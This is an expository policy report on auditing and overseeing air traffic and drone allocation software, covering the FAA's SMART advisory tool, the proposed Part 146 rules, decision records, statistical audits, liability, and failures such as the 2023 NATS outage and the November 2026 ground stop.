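Suppose the software and human planners each plan for the same 2,000 cases of congestion over several months, and their plans differ in 300. An expert who doesn't know which plan came from the software could compare all 300 pairs in 100 hours, at 20 minutes each. The agency should choose the criteria before it sees the results, and keep the same software version throughout the test.

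Silent running can't show what would have happened if the planners had followed the software. If the software recommended sending ten flights west and the planners held them on the ground, nobody knows whether the western sector could have handled them. Researchers have to simulate that outcome. The test also doesn't show how people will treat the advice once it affects real flights, including whether they'll stop checking it.

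A few months of silent running may also miss the conditions that matter most. A disruption that occurs once a year on average has only a 22% chance of occurring in a 90-day period. Agencies therefore do best to combine the three kinds of evidence: proofs for the hard limits, simulation for rare events, and silent running for the quality of live data.

### What Part 146 would ask of drone traffic companies

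The drone services near Dallas operate under FAA Letters of Acceptance. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108 and Part 146. Part 146 would replace these letters with a permanent approval system for traffic service providers, which the proposal calls "automated data service providers."

Smith explains in *FAA Part 146* that the FAA would certify the company and separately authorise each service it offers. A certified company authorised to compare flight plans, for example, would need a further authorisation to track drones in flight. This is sensible, because a well-run company can have a badly designed product. Companies could use industry standards to show that a service performs as it should, and the FAA would keep the power to inspect the companies.

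Smith's account of an industry meeting on the proposal is mostly favourable, but participants worried about reporting. If providers had to flag every tiny deviation from a planned path, operators might reserve more space to avoid nuisance alerts. Adding ten metres to each side of a 40-metre-wide block makes it 50% wider, so a requirement meant to improve safety could use up scarce airspace. Public safety officials feared that their unpredictable missions wouldn't fit the scheduling rules, and others feared that the cost of compliance would leave operators dependent on a few large providers. Smith expects competition to keep prices down, which may happen in Dallas, but a small town might attract only one provider.

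A certificate would also be weak evidence of fairness. A provider that applied first come, first served flawlessly could be certified even though that method rewards companies for filing early. The FAA would have to address fairness in its rule or in the standards it accepts.

The final rule text sent to the White House still isn't public, so it isn't known whether Part 146 survives. Lint, who works on certification for Boeing's drone traffic company SkyGrid, has argued against dropping it. Without Part 146, Lint says, operators would have no way to rely on certified outside services, and section 932 of the FAA's 2024 reauthorisation act would still require the agency to set up a method for approving providers. SkyGrid would benefit from the rule, but the legal argument doesn't depend on that. If the final text leaves out Part 146, the FAA will need another way to approve providers, and the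 present letters could stay in use for years.

### The dispute over how the FAA tested SMART

Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, objected to SMART on the day it went into use, 21 September 2026. He asked the FAA to suspend the tool until controllers' feedback and "independently verified stress testing" had shown it to be safe (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). A conversation with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of his worries, according to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). A week later, he still signed a longer list of questions.

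In a letter of 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked for a pause and for answers by 19 October. Most of the questions in the copy released by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) concerned ordinary paperwork. The lawmakers asked whether an official had formally decided to put SMART into service, whether the FAA had completed and signed its own safety risk document, and whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date. They also asked which models SMART uses and how it performs in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage.

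One question concerned a White House memorandum, M-25-21, which classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before use, have their impact assessments independently reviewed, and train the operators. If the department had decided that SMART was not high-impact, the lawmakers wanted to see the written decision. This is probably their best question, because there should be a document whether or not the department classed SMART as high-impact.

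The government replied mostly by describing what SMART does. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that on 13 October Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers would always control the airspace. The FAA said in an email that it was still testing SMART, training employees and assessing the programme. Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* points out that this left unclear what training local decision-makers had completed and how anyone had checked their competence.

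| What the lawmakers asked in October | The government's public response by 24 November |
|---|---|
| Was there a formal decision and a signed safety document? | No answer reported |
| How did the FAA validate the models? | Testing continues |
| What training did staff receive? | Training continues |
| Who decides whether to use a recommendation? | FAA staff review each one, and local managers can decline it |
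| Can specialists override a recommendation after a local manager accepts it? | No answer reported |
| What results would justify expansion? | No criteria reported, but the FAA expanded SMART nationwide |

The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before nationwide use. The FAA announced the expansion on 10 November, with 40 days of the evaluation left, and its announcement did not address the questions about testing and training, Ryan reported. The tool was also already in use during the evaluation, since staff were acting on its recommendations. The first 50 days were in autumn, so they included neither the summer thunderstorm season nor midwinter. Even if all 180 reroutes went well, the true rate of harmful reroutes could still be as high as one in 60, by the rule of three.

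The initial task may have been narrow as well. Shepardson reported that the FAA planned to use SMART first to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather, and later also to coordinate schedules and routes before departure. Good results on the first task wouldn't show that SMART was ready for the second, which affects many more flights and gives airlines more to dispute.

Twenty-four House Democrats led by Rick Larsen wrote again on 24 November. They criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and said they had received no substantive information showing that the FAA had validated it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. They asked for the validation data and details of the back-ups by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers.

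The letter also mentioned a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, three days after the expansion. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system, so the timing is not evidence against SMART. A more relevant concern in the letter is that, according to some reports, the agency may have retaliated against staff for questioning how quickly it was rolling the tool out. Nobody has publicly established that it did, but if staff are afraid to report problems, a trial will look more successful than it was.

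### Whether an advisory tool needs less proof

According to *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026), the government's underlying argument is that SMART only makes recommendations, which FAA staff are free to reject.

Normal safety practice supports part of this argument. DO-278A requires less evidence when a failure would do less harm, and EASA expects less of a tool that helps a person choose than of one that acts. It would be wasteful to require as much proof for software that suggests delaying a departure by 20 minutes as for a collision avoidance system.

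But human review is one of the safeguards in the argument, so the FAA also needs evidence about the reviewers. Suppose SMART makes 2,200 recommendations a day, or one for every twenty US flights, and one in 1,000 is harmful. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones, one gets through about every four and a half days. If they catch half, more than one gets through each day. Earlier experiments with automated advice give reason to doubt that reviewers would catch 90% without training.

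The safeguard that the FAA mentions most often is that its specialists can reject a recommendation. The agency could measure how well this works by placing 100 bad recommendations among several thousand sound ones in a simulator and counting how many of the bad ones the specialists reject. If they rejected 90, the true rate would probably lie between about 82% and 95%. The test would take a few weeks and need no access to the model's code.

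Calling SMART advisory doesn't settle its status under the White House memorandum either. The memorandum treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, and a recommendation that local managers nearly always accept could meet that description. The share they decline would help show whether it does. The advisory label is accurate if they decline one in five for good reasons. If they decline only one in 500, either SMART is extremely good or hardly anyone is checking its recommendations, and the FAA should find out which before expanding its role.

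## Auditing an allocator in use

An *audit* checks decisions an allocator has already made against stated criteria. In a simple audit of SMART, somebody would record each recommendation and later count how many the local managers declined. Approval comes earlier and relies on tests. Live monitoring runs alongside the system and raises an alarm when, for example, a weather feed stops updating. Accident investigation starts with a harmful event and works back to its causes. An audit can be done without an accident, and it might find that an allocator has refused one company's flights too often for six months, although the software passed its tests and no alarm went off.

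### Rules, results and single decisions

A *compliance audit* checks whether the allocator followed its own rules. For the drone conflict check near Dallas, an auditor could run the stored requests through a separately written program and compare its answers with the originals. People checking by hand can use a random sample. If 1% of decisions break the rules, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

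An *outcome audit* checks whether the results were safe and fair, by whatever measure of fairness officials have chosen. A *reconstruction* works out why the allocator refused or moved a particular flight, usually because the operator has complained.

A provider that passes one of these audits may still fail the others. One that applied first come, first served perfectly would pass the compliance audit but could fail the outcomes audit because of speculative filing. If it stored only the plans it accepted, nobody could reconstruct a refusal.

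### A decision record for one refused flight

A *decision record* holds the inputs, software version, options, output and human response that an auditor needs to reconstruct one allocation. The table shows the record for an invented case in which a courier company asks to fly routine blood samples along a street where a parcel drone already has a reservation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request and clock times | Courier's request; sent 14:01:12, received 14:01:12 |
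| Flight requested | 60 to 100 metres above the street, 14:04 to 14:07 |
| Priority claimed | Ordinary |
| Competing plan | Parcel flight accepted at 13:52; 50 to 90 metres, 14:02 to 14:05 |
| Other inputs and their age | Wind reading from 13:36; landing pad bookings from 14:01 |
| Versions | Priority rules 7; conflict check 4.2; arrival forecast model 3.1 |
| Options rejected | Leave one minute later: pad busy on arrival. Fly above 90 metres: over the height limit. Use the next street: noise cap reached |
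| Output and reason | Refused at 14:01:13; no free plan in the next ten minutes |
| Human response | Courier asked for a review; duty officer upheld the refusal after eight seconds |
| What happened next | Courier flew at 14:31; pad stood empty from 14:08 to 14:11 |

The two plans are the overlapping ones from the earlier street example, so they did conflict, and the parcel company had filed first. A compliance audit of the conflict check would therefore find nothing wrong.

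The mistake is in the first rejected option. Leaving a minute later would have avoided the parcel drone, but the forecasting model predicted a headwind that would delay the courier's drone until 14:11, when another drone was due at the landing pad. The wind reading was 25 minutes old, but the approved limit in this example is ten minutes. When the auditor runs the same version of the model with a reading from 14:00, the courier's drone arrives at 14:09. It needs the pad for 90 seconds, so it would have left before the other drone arrived. The software should have offered a one-minute delay, but the samples waited 27 minutes.

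An ordinary log would not have revealed this. It would have shown a request, a real conflict and a refusal, just as it does when the system correctly refuses a request.

The record needs two clock times because a provider that holds a request for a couple of seconds can change who counts as first. For a learned model, the recorded version must identify an exact copy of its weights and any random seed, since some models can give different answers to the same input. The time the duty officer spent on a decision is also worth recording, because eight seconds, for example, is too short to check the age of a wind reading.

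The records need little storage. At 10 kilobytes a record, 600 requests an hour would fill about 53 gigabytes a year, less than many phones hold. Weather data and copies of the model take more room, but one copy serves thousands of decisions. Privacy is a better reason to delete records, but a provider can meet much of that concern by sealing them and opening them only for an audit. Each record can also include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that changing one record alters every later fingerprint. The auditor can then detect edits by comparing the fingerprints with a copy that the regulator collected at the time.

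### What providers already have to keep

International standards require air traffic services to keep radio and surveillance recordings for at least 30 days, and longer when an investigation needs them. The EU's U-space regulation sets the same minimum for drone traffic providers. That period suits accident investigators, who know within hours that they need the recordings, but an unfair pattern in an allocator's decisions can take months to notice.

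In the United States, the FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024) guides the approval of drone traffic services. Under the matrix, a provider should keep all service data for at least 45 days and hand them over within three business days of a request. The provider should also log enough to reconstruct events, stamp each entry in universal time and control its software versions. The matrix cites the ASTM F3548-21 standard for clock synchronisation and the retention of incident data. This is all guidance, and providers may propose alternatives.

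The 45 days are awkward for auditors because the Shared Airspace rules normally require providers to delete one another's data within the same period. An auditor who starts on day 50 may find that a provider still has its own plans but not the rival plans it compared them with.

F3548-21 includes one regular audit, which covers how operators fly. ASTM (2022) pairs conflict detection with a service called aggregate conformance monitoring. After each flight, the provider reviews the operator's recent flights to see whether its drones stayed inside their planned blocks as often as they should, and notifies the operator if they didn't. The FAA's matrix has no similar check on whether providers' refusals were correct or fell evenly on different companies.

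Providers can also use shared tests. CANSO's *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived* describes InterUSS, a Linux Foundation project founded in 2019, whose open-source test suite lets providers test their services against each other. The FAA wants a report from an accepted test program before it approves strategic conflict detection. One InterUSS report lists checks against the F3548-21 requirements and marks some "Pass" and others "Not tested", so even a long report with no failures can leave requirements untested.

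These tests show whether systems exchange plans correctly, not which operators lost out in past allocations. An auditor could still borrow the method and send a test copy of the software pairs of requests that differ only in the operator's name. If the program follows fixed rules, even one pair with different answers would need explaining. The provider would have to prove that the test copy matches the software in service.

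The matrix's main gaps for learned models are that it doesn't explicitly require records of the version behind each decision, the age of the inputs or the options the software rejected. Version control only shows an auditor which versions existed. The FAA could interpret its phrase "event reconstruction" to cover all three records, and should say so. The EU AI Act generally requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would suit an outcome audit better than 45 days, though the Act applies to aviation only indirectly.

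It isn't clear what records the FAA keeps about its own allocator. The October letter released by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez asked whether the agency records accepted and overridden SMART recommendations in its National Traffic Management Log or something similar. The FAA has not answered publicly.

### Did SMART save ten minutes a flight?

The FAA credits SMART with saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight across 180 rerouted flights, or about 30 hours and 14,400 gallons in total. BigGo Finance values the fuel at roughly $62,000.

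The number of rerouted flights is easy to document, but the savings are an estimate. Estimating them requires comparing each flight's actual arrival time with a prediction of when it would have arrived on its original route, and the FAA hasn't published how those predictions were made.

Predictions of this kind can make savings appear where there are none. Suppose every flight in a group would be 20 minutes late, but the forecast delays are 10, 20 or 30 minutes equally often. Planners reroute the flights with a forecast of 30, which are the ones whose delays were overestimated. Even if the new routes make no difference, those flights arrive 20 minutes late, so the calculated saving is ten minutes per flight.

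Comparing this autumn with last autumn would be no better, because the government shutdown disrupted traffic in October and November 2025, and SMART would look good against those months regardless of how it performed.

A random comparison would avoid both problems. SMART could forecast every period of congestion, but planners would see its advice in only a randomly chosen half of them. In the other half they would work as they did before September, so the trial would remove no existing protection. Each random assignment should cover a whole area for several hours, because moving one flight changes the delays of others.

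Delays to those other flights could outweigh the saving. If a sector can accept 75 aircraft an hour, or one every 48 seconds, and is already full, a rerouted flight takes one of those places and delays each flight behind it by 48 seconds until there is a gap. If 15 flights are delayed, they lose 12 minutes in total, more than the ten that the rerouted flight gained. But the FAA's figure may also understate the benefit, because flights still in the original queue move up when one leaves it.

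The trial therefore has to measure the average delay of every flight in the area, and it should also count cancellations, because airlines had warned that an abrupt switch to SMART could cause unnecessary ones. The effect on delay will be small. If 40 flights share a period of congestion and SMART saves ten minutes on two of them, the average falls by half a minute. If the average delay varies between such periods with a standard deviation of five minutes, the FAA would need about 1,570 periods with the advice and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A forecast made before each draw could explain much of that variation. If it explained three-quarters, about 390 periods of each kind would be enough. At ten periods a day across the country, the trial would take 11 weeks, which would have fitted within the 90-day evaluation that lawmakers expected.

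The FAA could have made a simpler comparison by introducing SMART at a few centers at a time, in random order. It lost that option when it extended SMART to all 22 centers in November, but it can still withhold the advice at random.

### The request to the Government Accountability Office

On 13 October most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine SMART. According to *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026), they wanted the GAO to investigate how the FAA had developed and deployed the tool and managed the safety risks, and to identify the measurable results the agency uses to judge it. They worried that SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

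The request for the FAA's measures is the most useful part, because it could reveal the baseline for the ten-minute figure. GAO has a legal right to agency records, and it gives requests from committee leaders of either party more weight than those from individual members. GAO had not publicly announced a review by early December.

GAO is willing to criticise the FAA. Its *Air Traffic Control Systems* (September 2026) found that the FAA had no reliable cost estimate or integrated schedule for its wider modernisation programme. But such reviews usually take many months, and GAO can only recommend changes, so it can't switch SMART off itself.

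### How many contests an outcome audit needs

Suppose two delivery companies often want the same airspace at nearly the same time, and the rules favour neither. Each should win about half of these contests. An auditor wants to know whether one company is really winning 55%.

The auditor chooses a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size, which statisticians call the power of the test. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The number of contests needed is about

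n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.55 − 0.50)² = 784

With 784 contests, a fair system would give each company about 392 wins. The auditor would look into any result of 420 or more.

If one flight in 20 led to an evenly matched contest, a quiet site with 130 flights a day, like those near Dallas, would need about four months to produce enough contests for an auditor to reliably detect a company winning 55% of them. If the provider deleted its records after 45 days, the auditor would have only about 290 contests to examine, enough to reliably detect a company winning 58% but not one winning 55%.

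An auditor needs even more contests to test many companies. If the auditor separately tested each of the 17 participants in the FAA's drone traffic evaluation at the 5% level, and the tests were independent, there would be a 58% chance of at least one false alarm even if the system were perfectly fair. Dividing the 5% among the 17 tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but raises the requirement to about 1,460 contests for each company.

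An auditor can use a significant result to decide where to investigate. The winning company might own the provider, or it might have a faster connection to the shared index. The regulator would handle these cases very differently, and the decision records should show which one occurred.

### Who should do the auditing

The regulator has the staff, legal powers and technical knowledge to audit an allocator. The FAA is a reasonable choice for auditing drone traffic providers, and in its matrix it already asks for a way to monitor or test each service. It is a poor choice for auditing SMART because it bought the tool, runs it and has publicly called its launch a success. An office that reports to the same administrator would find it hard to conclude otherwise. An outside body, such as GAO or a contractor selected by GAO or the transport department's inspector general, would be more credible.

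Competing operators have the strongest motive to find bias in an allocator, and they often notice it first. But they also have a motive to invent it, and a full audit would show them where their rivals' customers live. A good compromise is to let any operator see the complete records of its own refused flights, with rivals' details hidden, and take complaints to an auditor who can see everything.

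The conflict of interest is strongest when a provider also flies drones, as Wing does. The design used near Dallas limits the risk, because providers compare plans and no company can turn down a rival's flight. But a provider that also served other delivery companies could send its own plans to the shared index immediately and delay its clients' plans by two seconds. It would then win nearly every close contest while following the published rule. A receipt showing when the provider received each request would expose the delay.

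Companies with a stake in the results also help write the standards. DroneTalks' *The ASTM UTM USS Interoperability Standard* introduces Mike Glasgow as Wing's lead for traffic management architecture and standards and co-chair of the ASTM group developing the standard. This overlap is a good reason for a regulator to decide for itself which fairness checks to add, although it is normal in a young industry, where few other people have the expertise, and isn't evidence of bias.

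Airlines faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when American and United owned the reservation systems that most US travel agents used. Each system listed its owner's flights ahead of better ones from competitors. Regulators banned biased displays in 1984. The airlines had followed their own display rules, so a compliance audit would have missed the bias, but it was visible in the bookings.

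SMART has a similar weak point in its supplier, Air Space Intelligence, which sells route-planning software to airlines. An outcome audit should compare the delays of airlines that buy from the company with those of airlines that don't, and the company should not calculate the savings itself. For drone providers, the regulator should choose the auditor and bill the provider, since a provider that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

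### Reporting mistakes without blame

Audits rely on records, which don't reveal every problem. If a planner accepts a bad reroute, notices in time and cancels it, the log will show only an ordinary change of plan. Aviation learns about such cases by offering protection to people who report them.

The American scheme followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a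 penalty. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

An allocator needs the same kind of channel, open to planners, controllers, drone operators and the providers' engineers. Someone outside the FAA should run it, especially after reports that the agency may have retaliated against staff who raised concerns about SMART.

No-blame reporting conflicts with liability, because an injured person needs evidence of the mistakes that staff admit in confidence. Staff would write fewer reports if every report could be used in court, but injured people could go uncompensated if none of the evidence could be. For accidents, US law compromises by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, while generally letting claimants use the facts that its investigators collected.

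The same distinction would work here. A planner's voluntary report would stay confidential, while the decision record would remain available to a court. In the blood sample case, the duty officer could safely report through the scheme that the shift was too busy to check refusals properly, and the courier could still obtain the record showing the old wind reading and the eight seconds.

The protection should cover only honest mistakes. A company that deliberately gives its own drones priority gains from doing so, and immunity would let it keep the gain.

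### Explanation, appeal, correction and suspension

An operator whose flight is refused first needs a reason specific enough to act on. The message "Pad busy at 14:11, based on wind at 13:36" would have let the courier's dispatcher spot the mistake at once, while "Conflict" would have been useless. Few operators have a legal right to such a reason. The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but not where the AI comes under aviation safety law. A regulator could require explanations as a condition of approval.

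An appeal about a single flight has to be decided within minutes to affect that flight. US law allows challenges to FAA orders in a federal appeals court, normally within 60 days, which suits a dispute about a rule but is too slow for a parcel delivery. The first appeal should therefore go to a duty officer who has time to look at the case and the power to change the result. An independent adjudicator could review patterns of refusals later.

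Correction means repairing the fault and finding everyone it affected. If the wind feed near the courier's route was out of date for an hour, the provider can rerun every request refused during that hour with the right data. It can't give back the lost time, but it could offer each affected operator priority the next time its request and a competing one are evenly matched.

The agency should decide in advance what will trigger a suspension, such as a certain share of harmful recommendations reaching local managers. Returning to the previous version of the software will sometimes be enough. The White House budget office, OMB, has already set one trigger for US agencies in memorandum M-25-21, which requires them to safely stop using any high-impact AI system that doesn't meet the minimum safety practices.

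Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The trial around Washington might have qualified, but a system covering the airspace of all 22 centers is hard to describe as limited in scale. An agency can also waive a requirement, but it must normally publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

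Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes that agencies must offer remedies or appeals to individuals affected by AI-enabled decisions. This requirement may not cover airlines, since they aren't individuals, and a passenger who misses a connection because of a reroute will probably never learn that software suggested it.

### Who pays

Most errors by an allocator will cause delays and expense without hurting anyone, and US courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses caused by someone else's carelessness unless a contract provides for them. The FAA expects drone operators and their providers to sign service agreements setting out their responsibilities, so the practical remedy is a clause that requires a fixed payment for each wrongful refusal. Airlines have no such agreement with the FAA over SMART.

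For injuries, by contrast, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence by its employees, including controllers. In December 2025 the government admitted liability in a lawsuit over the collision near Reagan National, partly because of a tower controller's conduct. But the Act exempts decisions that involve policy judgement, and in 1984 the Supreme Court applied that exemption to the way the FAA checks aircraft designs. The decision to deploy SMART nationwide would probably be exempt too, though the exemption might not cover a manager's breach of a mandatory procedure when accepting a reroute.

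The software's supplier could argue that it built what the government ordered. The Supreme Court accepted that defence for military equipment in 1988, provided the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier had disclosed the dangers it knew about. Lower courts disagree about whether the defence also protects civilian contractors. Someone injured by a delivery drone would normally sue the operator or provider under state law, and might have to work out which company's software was at fault.

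The EU's revised product liability directive makes that easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI and software supplied over the internet, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that come from updates they control. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property but not purely financial loss, so the courier with the late blood samples could not claim under it.

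The directive also gives companies a financial reason to keep good decision records. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to, the court presumes the product was defective. American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but that is little help to a claimant if the company never recorded which options its software rejected.

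## Keeping aircraft safe when the system stops or is wrong

Compensation comes after the harm, so an agency also has to plan for an allocator stopping or giving a wrong answer while aircraft are in the air.

### Five kinds of failure

The right first response depends on what has gone wrong.

| Failure | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped system | The allocator accepts no new flight plans | Hold departures and let airborne flights finish their plans |
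| Wrong answer nobody notices | The software books two drones onto one pad | None, until a separate check finds the error |
| Stale data | A plan relies on an old wind reading | Refuse to plan with data past its age limit |
| Cyberattack | An intruder sends false positions | Cut off the affected system and use one the intruder can't reach |
| Disagreement between systems | One system shows a block of airspace as free, another as taken | Apply a rule written beforehand |

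A stopped system is the easiest failure to notice. A wrong answer is more dangerous when it goes unnoticed, because people keep acting on it. Stale data can cause wrong answers even when the software has no faults. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, so a position that is ten seconds old may be wrong by that distance.

A cyberattack can look like any of the other four, but an attacker chooses the moment and may disable the backup first, so the failure rate of ordinary equipment is a poor guide to the risk. Recovery also takes longer because engineers must make sure that the intruder hasn't altered the software they are about to reload.

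When two systems disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If they disagree about whether a block of airspace is free, aircraft can avoid it and lose only a little time. When two aircraft are seconds from colliding, there is no similarly safe default, so one system's instructions need to have precedence already. Since the Überlingen mid-air collision, instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, have had precedence over those from air traffic controllers.

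### Why stopping is safe only on the ground

Planning software can stop safely because a parked aircraft can wait. When the FAA halted departures nationwide on 13 November 2026, more than 3,500 aircraft were already flying, according to a statement by Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy reported in Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026). Each had to keep flying until it had a runway. A small drone may have only minutes of battery left to find a landing pad.

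For aircraft in flight, the alternative to stopping is a *degraded mode*, a planned, reduced way of operating after part of a system has failed. The plan has to state how much traffic this mode can handle and how to reduce traffic to that level. Suppose controllers can normally follow 15 aircraft in a sector but only eight without their main display. If each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross and they are evenly spread, closing a full sector to new arrivals brings the number down to eight in nearly six minutes. Until then, there are too many aircraft to follow without a display, so a backup display needs to last at least that long.

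A backup is useless if the same fault disables both it and the main system. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*.

### The British failure of 28 August 2023

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how one flight plan shut down automatic flight planning in the UK on a public holiday in August 2023.

1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. One of its waypoints (named points along the route) was DVL, which stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
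2. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted the plan to a European format and added more waypoints. One of them was Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL.
3. The software at NATS, the British air traffic company, found where the flight would enter UK airspace and looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because neither appeared in the original plan.
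4. The third candidate was Deauville. The software found the code DVL in the original plan and accepted it, but that DVL was Devil's Lake. The flight now seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it.
5. The primary system treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, to keep the error away from controllers.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same match and disconnected itself as well.

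All of this took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This setup protects against a broken machine but not against a mistake in the program.

The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this combination occurred. But NATS's specification required it to handle duplicate names, and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, failed to include that logic in the code. A test with two identical codes in the right places could have revealed the omission.

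Controllers still had stored data for the next four hours of flights, but it became outdated as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour, and they prioritised changes for aircraft already flying. NATS and Eurocontrol limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. The limits delayed take-offs in Europe and neighbouring regions, so they couldn't hold back a flight from Los Angeles or one that had already departed.

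The repair was slow because the faulty plan kept returning. A separate message system kept it at the front of a queue until the planning software confirmed it had dealt with it. Every time engineers reconnected the two systems, the plan went through again and shut down the planning software. Both systems were working as designed, and NATS's engineers knew each one better than the connection between them. An on-call engineer needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. More than four hours passed before anyone called the manufacturer, which then found the solution in about 30 minutes.

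NATS lifted the last limits at 18:03. The failure caused no safety incidents, which the review calls a significant achievement by the staff. But it affected more than 700,000 passengers, some for days, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. The software followed fixed instructions and contained no AI. Investigators haven't attributed any of the American failures below to AI either.

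### American failures from 2023 to 2026

On 11 January 2023, the FAA system that sends pilots notices about hazards such as closed runways failed, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide (CNN, 2023). The Star-Telegram reported that the order ended just before 9 a.m. Eastern time, after more than 3,700 delays and 640 cancellations. The FAA later said that contractors had accidentally deleted files while synchronising the live database with its backup. As in Britain, the backup was too closely tied to the original to restore service, but stopping departures meant that the failure mostly affected aircraft still on the ground.

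The Newark failure was more dangerous because it affected flights in progress. On 28 April 2025, the controllers in Philadelphia who guide aircraft into Newark lost radar and radio for up to 90 seconds. Duffy said the main communication line had failed and the backup had not started. In 90 seconds an aircraft at 250 knots covers about six nautical miles, twice the distance controllers usually keep between aircraft near an airport.

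In March 2026, equipment failed twice at the Potomac control facility, which handles approaches to Washington's three main airports. In a letter released by Senator Kaine's office (2026), ten members of Congress wrote that the failures had put staff in hospital and grounded flights. They asked the FAA for the specific causes and a plan to keep airspace open during such failures. Because staff had to evacuate the building, spare computers inside it would not have helped much.

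The halt on 13 November 2026 lasted more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001. Its cause is fairly well established. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the explanation FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House committee on 1 December. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was installing a router, a device that directs network traffic, after a first attempt on 21 October had failed. The router again had trouble because of a flaw in a fibre-optic line, and the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centers, at times on both primary and backup lines.

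The companies involved disagree about the blame. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the contractor L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Both could be right, because a forced configuration may expose an incompatibility that a normal one would not. Duffy concluded that his department must watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).

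A second new router, in Amarillo, Texas, had been running for about three weeks. *US flight shutdown* (Lacsina, 2026) reports that investigators detected excessive traffic from it when the Arkansas router came on. Trying out a single router first might therefore not have revealed the problem. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked both sites.

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations, not all of them caused directly by the stop, and Reuters put the number above 18,000. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA and SMART's supplier both ruled out the tool as a cause.

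In both nationwide stops, the FAA could keep parked aircraft on the ground. The second was more dangerous because controllers needed the unreliable radar and radio to guide aircraft already in the air.

### The crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix. Amazon's ground crews looked for new obstacles from rooftops every morning and again around midday. Their scan at about 6:58 that morning found nothing in the way. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49. These times come from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the accident investigators' records.

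The scan was correct when the crew made it, but it was almost three hours old at the time of the collision. With one scan at seven and the next at noon, a new crane could stand in the drones' path for more than four hours before anyone recorded it. More frequent scans would shorten that gap, and requiring builders to report cranes would also help, but drones would still need a way to detect obstacles that nobody has reported.

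The second collision should have been easier to prevent. It happened at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports, while the crane operator was still assessing the first strike. The first drone's data had stopped about two minutes after the drone climbed away from the depot. If the second drone made a similar trip, it took off about seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped. A rule that closes the airspace around any missing drone's last known position would have kept the second drone on the ground, even if nobody knew about the crane.

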